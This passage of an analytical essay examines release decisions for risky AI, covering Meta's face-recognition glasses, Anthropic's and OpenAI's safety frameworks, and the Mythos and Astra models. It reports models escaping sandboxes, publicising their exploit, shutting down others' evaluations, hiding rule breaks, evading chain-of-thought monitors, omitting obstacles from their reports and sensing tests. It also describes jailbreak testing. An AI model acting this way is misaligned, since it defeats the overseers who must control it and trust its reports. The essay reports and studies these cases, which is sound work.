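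The New York Times gave a fuller account in February 2026, as summarised by MacRumors. Meta's internal name for the feature was Name Tag. It would let wearers identify people and learn about them through Meta's AI assistant. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, reportedly wanted it because it would make the assistant more useful and set the glasses apart from competitors'. Wearers would not be able to look up just anyone. Meta was considering two galleries, one of people the wearer was connected to on a Meta platform and another that would also include strangers with public accounts on a service such as Instagram.

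For strangers with public accounts, the second gallery would have nearly the same effect as I-XRAY. People make an Instagram account public so that others can see their pictures, and they do not expect anyone to use it to identify them on the train.

An internal memo from May 2025 described Meta's plan to release face recognition first to people attending a conference for the blind and then to the general public. The conference release did not happen. The plan was to launch in a "dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups expected to attack the company would be busy with other concerns.

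This memo is the strongest evidence about Meta's reasons. When it was written, Meta had already paid for the Illinois and Texas settlements, and any concern about stalkers was as valid as it had been in 2021. The people who wrote it thought only the strength of the opposition had changed. One memo may not represent everybody at Meta, and a company can care about abuse and plan its publicity at the same time. Still, Bosworth had said four years earlier that the company needed to have this debate with the public, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to launch when opponents were least able to take part.

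The memo was wrong about the company's critics. In March 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) published a letter from 64 organisations that opposed the plan and quoted the memo. On March 17 Markey, Wyden and Senator Jeff Merkley sent Zuckerberg a long list of questions (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked how Meta would get consent from bystanders, whether it would match faces to Instagram and Facebook profiles, and whether it would share results with the police. In April more than 70 organisations signed another letter, organised by the American Civil Liberties Union, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that also signed it. By late May the attorney general of Texas, the state that had won the $1.4 billion settlement, had opened an investigation into the glasses, according to EPIC's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* (2026).

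After WIRED found the NameTag code in Meta's phone app in June, EFF also examined the app and described how the feature would work. The software would turn every new face the glasses captured into a faceprint of 2,048 numbers and compare it with faceprints stored on the wearer's phone. It would also have kept faces it did not recognise, according to Constantin.

EFF called the feature's code "active", while most reports described it as switched off. An experiment by another researcher explains the difference. The researcher connected a phone to a computer, opened the app in developer mode and added a face to the database by hand. The matching then worked, and the glasses detected the face whenever it came into view. Ordinary users had no way to add faces, and their databases contained none to match.

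Nobody outside Meta could tell where the faceprints in the database would have come from, and so whether they would have been of the user's contacts or of strangers. The code found in June suits a gallery of contacts much better. If each of a faceprint's 2,048 numbers takes up four bytes, a common format, the faceprint is about eight kilobytes. Five hundred contacts would then need four megabytes, about as much as a single photograph. A million Instagram users would need eight gigabytes, which is a lot to store on a phone, although compression could shrink it. The code also fits Meta's statement that it was not building a central database of faces, and keeping faceprints on customers' phones might help the company argue that it does not collect them. Storing the faces of unrecognised passers-by would be harder to defend under a law like that of Illinois, because they cannot have consented.

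Meta took the code out of the app the day after WIRED's story. "No final decision has been made on what to do here, if anything," Meta's Andy Stone said the following Monday, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Quintin and Alajaji credited the public outcry for the removal in EFF's *VICTORY* (2026). Meta denied that the timing was related to the report, but the code had been in the app since January, so a coincidence seems unlikely. Meta removed the code only from customers' phones, and nothing suggests that it destroyed its own copy.

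In September a group of parents and children in California and Illinois filed a proposed class action alleging that Meta used their Facebook and Instagram pictures without permission to develop NameTag and train other AI models. The evidence described so far is indirect. It consists of reports that employees claimed NameTag could recognise people from their Meta connections or public Instagram accounts, and a Meta patent on matching faces to profile photographs. Meta called the case meritless and denied that it was building a "universal" database, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026). The allegations are unproven, but if the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs may be able to make Meta disclose where the faceprints came from.

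According to press reports, Wyden and Markey's letter of October 29 was mainly about the glasses in general, not face recognition. The senators objected to "a product tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" (quoted in Yildirim, *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*, 2026). They asked whether Meta had tested the product's safety before selling it, how people tamper with the recording light, and when employees or contractors can see customers' footage (Engadget, *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*, 2026). They wanted answers by November 25, and by early December no news outlet had reported a reply.

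Google, meanwhile, was about to start selling its own glasses, due in shops from December 10. It has kept the rule it made for Glass. Its policies for the new glasses prohibit face recognition and the identification of bystanders, and software on the wearer's phone obscures bystanders' faces before pictures reach Gemini, Google's AI assistant. But Biometric Update pointed out that approved apps from other companies can get pictures from the camera, and that Google's technical documents do not describe anything in the operating system that would stop such an app from identifying the people in them. Google may remove offending apps from its own store, but its documents do not explain how it would police apps installed from elsewhere. As with Glass, the ban may depend largely on developers choosing to obey it.

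### The case for releasing it

Glasses that recognise faces would greatly help some people. A blind person who enters a room often cannot tell who is in it until somebody speaks. People with face blindness, who struggle to recognise even familiar faces, can walk past a close friend without knowing it. Hill wrote that the hat-mounted phone would be a godsend for both groups. Even the senators who opposed NameTag in March acknowledged that face recognition might offer real benefits to people who are blind or have poor sight.

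The argument is strongest when the glasses can identify only people the wearer already knows. Sighted people recognise friends and colleagues all day without asking for consent, and the glasses would let a blind person do the same. They would not reveal a stranger's name, and they would make few mistakes, many of which the wearer could correct by talking to the person.

Limiting the gallery to contacts still leaves some dangers. Many stalkers are former partners, who have plenty of photographs of their victims. The glasses could help such a stalker notice his victim in a crowd, perhaps after she had changed her hair. They would also have to scan everyone else's face to find the wearer's contacts. And a company that has built the matching software and sold millions of pairs could enlarge the gallery later with an update.

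Meta could reduce these risks by adding a person to the gallery only when that person agrees, for instance by looking into the glasses and saying yes. In their March letter, the senators asked how Meta would verify that everybody in a wearer's gallery had consented. This rule would stop an ex-partner from adding a woman using only old photographs of her. It would also make the feature less convenient and rule out the gallery of public Instagram accounts.

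Starting with a conference for the blind could have been a sensible staged release, since it would have reached the people with the most to gain. But according to the memo, Meta planned to release the feature to the general public next, at a time when critics would be focused on other things. A company that wanted to find out whether the benefits outweighed the harm would have reason to involve those critics, and to publish how often the glasses misidentified people before selling the feature more widely. Meta could still do this, since it says it has made no final decision.

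## How AI companies decide whether to release a dangerous model

The largest AI developers have published safety frameworks for their most capable models. A *safety framework* is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. These policies are closer to a test that a product must pass before release, which Google and Meta never published for face recognition. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Both policies are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them at any time, as Anthropic has done eight times.

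### From the first tests to a published decision

Testing starts while a model is still in training. For hacking, the simplest tests are puzzles in which the model must break into a small, deliberately flawed program and retrieve hidden text. Harder tests use real software with known flaws. In the hardest, the model must find *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so have had no days to fix. Nobody can run a full test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, so companies run partial ones. In one Anthropic test, biology graduates used the model to write a plan for a catastrophe, and experts judged whether the plan would work.

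Companies run many of these tests on a version of the model that has no safeguards and rarely refuses, so the score indicates what somebody could do after getting past the refusals. The score is a minimum because testers have limited time and money. Outside testers who tried Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that later found the attacks on cryptographic algorithms, saw that its performance was still rising when the model reached their limit on how much text it could generate.

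The company then compares the results with its *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. Companies describe thresholds in words, not scores, so somebody has to judge whether the results amount to, say, "significant help" with a weapon. If the evidence is unclear, a company can treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold until further tests show whether it has.

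Next, the company assesses its *safeguards*, the measures that limit misuse. The model may refuse a request, separate software may block it, and staff may close an account. Safeguards against hacking are hard to design because defenders and attackers make much the same requests. Anthropic sorts these requests into three groups. It plans to block requests that almost never have an innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm, in any strong model it makes generally available. It also expects to block most requests to build an *exploit*, working code that takes advantage of a flaw, although security professionals build them too. Searching for flaws is so common in honest work that Anthropic only monitors it. Testers then attack the safeguards, looking for *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

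Companies also give outside testers access to unreleased models. Two research organisations, METR and Epoch AI, tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private one. Outside testers can find things that a company missed or preferred not to look for, but the company decides who gets access and for how long, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets them veto a release.

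Senior managers make the final decision. The company then publishes its reasons in a *system card*, a long document that describes a model's abilities, tests and known faults. OpenAI dated Astra's system card September 3, 2026, the day it released the model, so outsiders who found a mistake in the reasoning were too late to prevent the release.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks compared

The two frameworks differ most in how they treat hacking and in when they would make the company stop.

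| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Current text | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025, with a revision under way since August 2026 |
| Dangerous abilities it covers | Making known chemical or biological weapons; making new ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Threshold for hacking | None | Two, called High and Critical |
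| What a crossed threshold leads to | Protections that the company has planned, and a published analysis of the risk | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the stricter of the two as written. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI's rules call for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard,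 according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI writes that specification itself and decides when it has met it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies more on disclosure. Every three to six months the company must publish a Risk Report, which estimates the danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. At least 200 employees get the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. An outside reviewer must examine the report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps govern Anthropic, asks for a review, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

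The policy also requires approval from the board and the trust, as well as the managers, when Anthropic justifies a decision mainly by arguing that competitors' models are just as dangerous. This is a sensible check on marginal-risk arguments, but it doesn't prohibit them.

Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two situations, and both concern models that can do the work of its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over everybody else. In the second, all its close competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe, and Anthropic has to match them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with three other companies and one of the others is careless. That situation is fairly likely, and it is when a careless release would be most tempting.

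### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview's abilities rose so quickly during training that Anthropic, for the first time, held a new model back from most of its own staff. Employees could previously use a new version as soon as it passed routine checks. This time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a small group tested it for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments. They gave the model a week's worth of real requests from the company's programmers and watched what it did. Security staff tried to persuade it to steal its own weights, and it refused. The team found no sign that the model had harmful goals of its own, and research leaders approved it for wider internal use on February 24, 2026.

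The review missed the worst behaviour. In the weeks that followed, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, the model was told to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It escaped, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Another early version, asked to stop one evaluation, shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. In a few rare cases, an early version broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

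Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. It said that such behaviour was rare and appeared mostly in long working sessions, which a one-day test could not reproduce. The short window had also encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures. The company plans to repeat the review for future models, with more realistic tests. Such reviews are worth doing, but this episode suggests that a clean result from a short one is limited evidence that a model is safe.

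Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking results. On Cybench, a standard set of puzzles, the model solved all 35 that Anthropic used, in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software, it succeeded on 83 per cent of 1,507 tasks, against 67 per cent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. An improvement of that size would hardly be a reason by itself to withhold a model.

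The difference was much greater when the task was to turn a flaw into an attack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an older version of the Firefox browser and asked it to build an exploit from one of them. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most promising flaws and could use four of them to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a working exploit would not have been enough to attack an ordinary Firefox user.

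Outside testers gave the model a simulated company network that they thought an expert would need more than ten hours to break into. It was the first model to finish the simulation. It failed on a simulation of the kind of network that runs industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own, but noted that their simulations lacked the defensive tools many real networks have.

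The most serious finding was that Mythos Preview, with little human guidance, found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and built exploits for many of them. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available and would instead give it to a limited set of partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

A footnote in the system card states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. Anthropic's assessment under the policy had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The policy was designed for the most extreme dangers, such as biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems, and it had no threshold for hacking, the capability that worried the company most.

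Rules written in advance cover only the dangers that their writers expect and consider severe enough. Anthropic's policy allowed it to release Mythos Preview, and its managers deserve credit for withholding the model anyway. But Anthropic was also free to reverse that choice. It had not set a standard that the model or its safeguards had to meet before release, so outsiders had nothing to check a release against. By June, Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos, and one of its product managers described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

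Withholding a powerful model is also good publicity, as some critics of OpenAI's GPT-2 decision pointed out in 2019. Publicity may have been a motive here, but a company that only wanted to impress people would have had little reason to describe its failed safety review in such detail.

### Astra, a model that crossed a written threshold

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The rating followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped from their sandbox and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Astra was not involved, but the accident made its hacking ability more worrying.

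On August 7 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also expanded its automated monitoring of models for dangerous behaviour, which it estimated used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Acting without proof was cautious, because waiting for it would have meant more weeks of work under the old protections.

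At the same time, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Several senior safety staff had left recently, including the head of safety systems.

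On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and published some of its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. The model might have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Working with human experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

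Even this threshold left much to judgement. The definition refers to "many" well-defended systems and to work without human intervention, but the evidence OpenAI described in most detail came from expert-led assessments involving one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that the model fell short of the threshold, as a company eager to avoid delay might have done.

To release Astra, OpenAI needed safeguards against people who would misuse it and against harmful actions by the model itself. On a set of hacking requests designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. OpenAI therefore did not rely on refusals alone, and has other software that looks for abuse and can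 restrict suspicious accounts. Because of this software, and because real attempts aren't independent, the true risk may be much lower.

OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face accident to test how the model itself behaves. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and left a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding computer system instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attempted the attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

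OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. The company called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed, but released it in phases. Businesses got it first so that they could fix weaknesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

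One of the safeguards had become weaker. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before it answers. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in those notes. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded that these results came mostly from tests in which testers had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This is a reasonable defence of the release, but it is less reassuring about future models, because a company that can't read a model's reasoning has to rely more on the model's good behaviour in tests.

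Anthropic's policy placed no restriction on Mythos Preview, yet the company gave it only to a limited set of partners. OpenAI began a broad release of Astra within a month, even though its framework put the model in its most dangerous category, Critical. That rating led to pauses, heavier monitoring and limits on the strongest features. But it required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards, and a company that is confident in its safeguards can meet that requirement quickly.

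### The model OpenAI held back, and its replacement

On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, linked the decision to security concerns. OpenAI gave a narrower explanation, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Both shortcomings are more serious if a model can break into computer systems.

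On September 20 a research model in training used a configuration error to get around OpenAI's network controls and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a model got out of control"). If the halt began at once, OpenAI cancelled the GPT-6.1 Astra release during it. The reason Bloomberg quoted for the cancellation does not mention the incident, so the timing may be a coincidence.

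The Critical rating alone did not stop GPT-6.1 Astra. In August the rating led to weeks of delay. In October OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rated Critical, to paying ChatGPT users and developers, with the protections it had built for Astra. Terra cost developers half as much as the model it replaced and could be used for routine work such as processing invoices.

Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a control system that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds. It also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The internal Safety Advisory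 Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

The new model was worse in some ways. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz highlighted OpenAI's finding, in the system card, that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had declined. OpenAI had adjusted the model's refusals in response, and Mowshowitz praised the company for reporting the decline plainly. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its conduct, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been a large improvement on the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

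GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz expected this kind of monitoring would soon have little value where it mattered most. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

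Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made a firmer promise than the company's current framework does. It publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptably low, regardless of what anyone else did. On February 24, 2026, the day staff got access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic replaced that policy with Version 3.0, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

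Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which every party would be better off if all held back, but any party that holds back alone loses out. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The careful developer could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

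Critics think this removes the point of a safety framework, because every developer can say that it would pause if the others did, and then nobody pauses. A commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic gave this one up before keeping it had required any sacrifice. On November 18, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

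GovAI took a position between the two. It thought honesty about Anthropic's limits was better than a commitment the company would not keep. It also valued the new Risk Reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI's conduct in August is some evidence against Anthropic's argument. At the height of its competition with Anthropic, OpenAI unilaterally paused part of its training, and within weeks it released a model that it said surpassed Anthropic's best. A few days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had published a 186-page report and said that it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI's example suggests that a developer can pause for two weeks without falling behind, but it doesn't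 show what would happen after a year-long pause, which is the case Anthropic's argument is about.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). Anthropic had also stopped general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the changes.

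In the same essay Amodei opposed a general pause and asked for laws that would require every leading developer to assess risks and let the government block risky training. This is consistent with the February argument, because a law can solve the collective action problem that one company's promise cannot. His position does not answer the complaint that Anthropic keeps building models it considers dangerous. The delay to training may also matter little, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

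The estimate does not cover the hold on general release. The hold may protect the public more, because a filter that blocks misuse works only if it is in place when people get the model. But Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has no rule that plainly required the hold. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic will decide for itself when the filters are good enough.

### What the US government can require

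No US law requires a company to get federal approval before it releases an AI model. Existing laws mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act obliges large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not let the state block releases. A company that broke its published framework could therefore face legal trouble in California, even though it wrote the framework itself. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

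Federal involvement before a release has been voluntary. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. In the same week of August, officials briefed some companies on a process for evaluating models before release. The companies did not know how long a review would take, who would see the models, or which models would count as advanced or risky enough to be reviewed. Later that month, Axios reported that the review was voluntary and that the government had not published its details.

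A request from a government that buys software and regulates its makers can put pressure on a company. But the company can decline, as OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have done when the National Security Agency reportedly asked them to suspend their cryptography research.

The government also has power as a customer. Semafor reported that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on September 3. A department's refusal to use a product may cost the developer a great deal of business, but it doesn't let the department decide whether anyone else can use it.

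Members of Congress want to go further. On the day of Astra's release, two of them introduced a bill to pause AI development, which Semafor described as largely symbolic. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by early December there were three more substantial proposals, none of which had become law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harmed third parties.

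Requiring a regulator's approval would take the final decision away from people who profit from a release. The regulator would still need judgement, because it would face the same vague thresholds and tests that models have outgrown as the companies, probably with fewer experts. Governments also have their own reasons to want a model that can break into computers, and might prefer to keep it for themselves. A regulator would also have to work quickly. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning the public about it, and most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start.

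## Forms of restricted release, and how long they work

Instead of an ordinary release, a developer can release weaker versions first, give access only to approved users, block some abilities in the public version, train the model to refuse certain requests, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. None of these restrictions works forever, because other developers keep building their own models.

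### Releasing in stages: GPT-2

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. In February 2019 it published the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It held back the others because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

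*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. It gave four research groups early access to the larger models. One group, at Cornell University, studied how well people could spot the model's writing and found diminishing returns from making the model larger. OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that they were writing code to do it. These people knew little about machine learning, and their interest had faded by mid-May. OpenAI thought media coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion.

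That is fair evidence about amateurs but very weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, who don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and they also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Meanwhile, students were rebuilding GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that students could make one. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because it had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, and motivated people could reproduce the rest.

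Staged release helps most when the small version's abilities are a good guide to the large one's. GPT-2's writing improved fairly smoothly with size, but hacking ability doesn't always grow that way. Claude Opus 4.6 could rarely turn Firefox crashes into working exploits, so a cautious release of that model would have given little warning of what Mythos Preview could do.

### Admitting only approved users

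Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, many of which build or maintain software that the internet depends on. They used it as an online service, which cost $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent and $125 per million generated, and Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits to cover the cost.

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

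Repairs went much more slowly, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Specialists checked 1,752 of them. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write repairs fast enough.

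So the programme gave defenders a head start in finding flaws, but there were too few people to fix them. Another figure in the update supports this. In three weeks, business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, had repaired more than 2,100 flaws. The comparison is imperfect because those companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers, and many of the flaws may have been minor. But it suggests that many defenders could have made substantial progress without the restricted model.

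In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join the programme (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A wider programme protects more software, but it also means more accounts that thieves could steal and more employees who could misuse their access.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme instead let everyone use GPT-5.5 but restricted what the model would do for them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access with a flaw that was already public. If an ordinary user asks for an exploit, GPT-5.5 declines and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw. A defender whom OpenAI has approved gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. If the same defender asks for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines, but a version called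 GPT-5.5-Cyber carries it out. OpenAI offers that version only to a smaller group that tests organisations' defences with permission.

GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses less but isn't meant to be much better at hacking. Even approved defenders are not supposed to get help with stealing passwords, hiding inside a network or attacking other people's systems. Since June 2026, individuals using the most permissive models have had to use phishing-resistant logins.

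These checks keep out strangers well but are much worse at detecting a bad purpose. A security tester with a grudge could pass them with a real name, a real employer and a secure login. OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised. Because the model is public, anybody with an ordinary account who gets past its safeguards can also use most of the same capabilities.

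### A public version beside a restricted one: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Mythos 5 had the hacking safeguards removed and replaced Mythos Preview, which it matched or slightly exceeded.

The difference is Fable 5's *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests for misuse. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. The classifiers also look for *distillation*, training a rival model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said that it had set the classifiers to be cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that more than 95 per cent of sessions never triggered them. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic blocked nearly all requests because it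 was no longer confident that it could tell dangerous questions from ordinary ones. Much of the burden therefore fell on biologists, at least until Anthropic admitted some of them to a programme for biologists.

Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tests in which nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards on almost any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough for its staff to notice. To help staff notice them, it keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

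The speed of the change is harder to judge. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recalled that in April the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic repeated on May 22 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model, then released one 18 days later. It had said that better safeguards were coming in the near future, and they may have been nearly finished. But without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or Anthropic had lowered its requirements.

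The first attempt lasted three days. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. That included the Glasswing partners, who had passed its checks and were using the model for defence. The order came after someone found a way round the safeguards, although TestingCatalog (2026) reported that the problem was limited and that other language models shared it. Anthropic later restored both models.

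### Refusals: GPT-4 and faces

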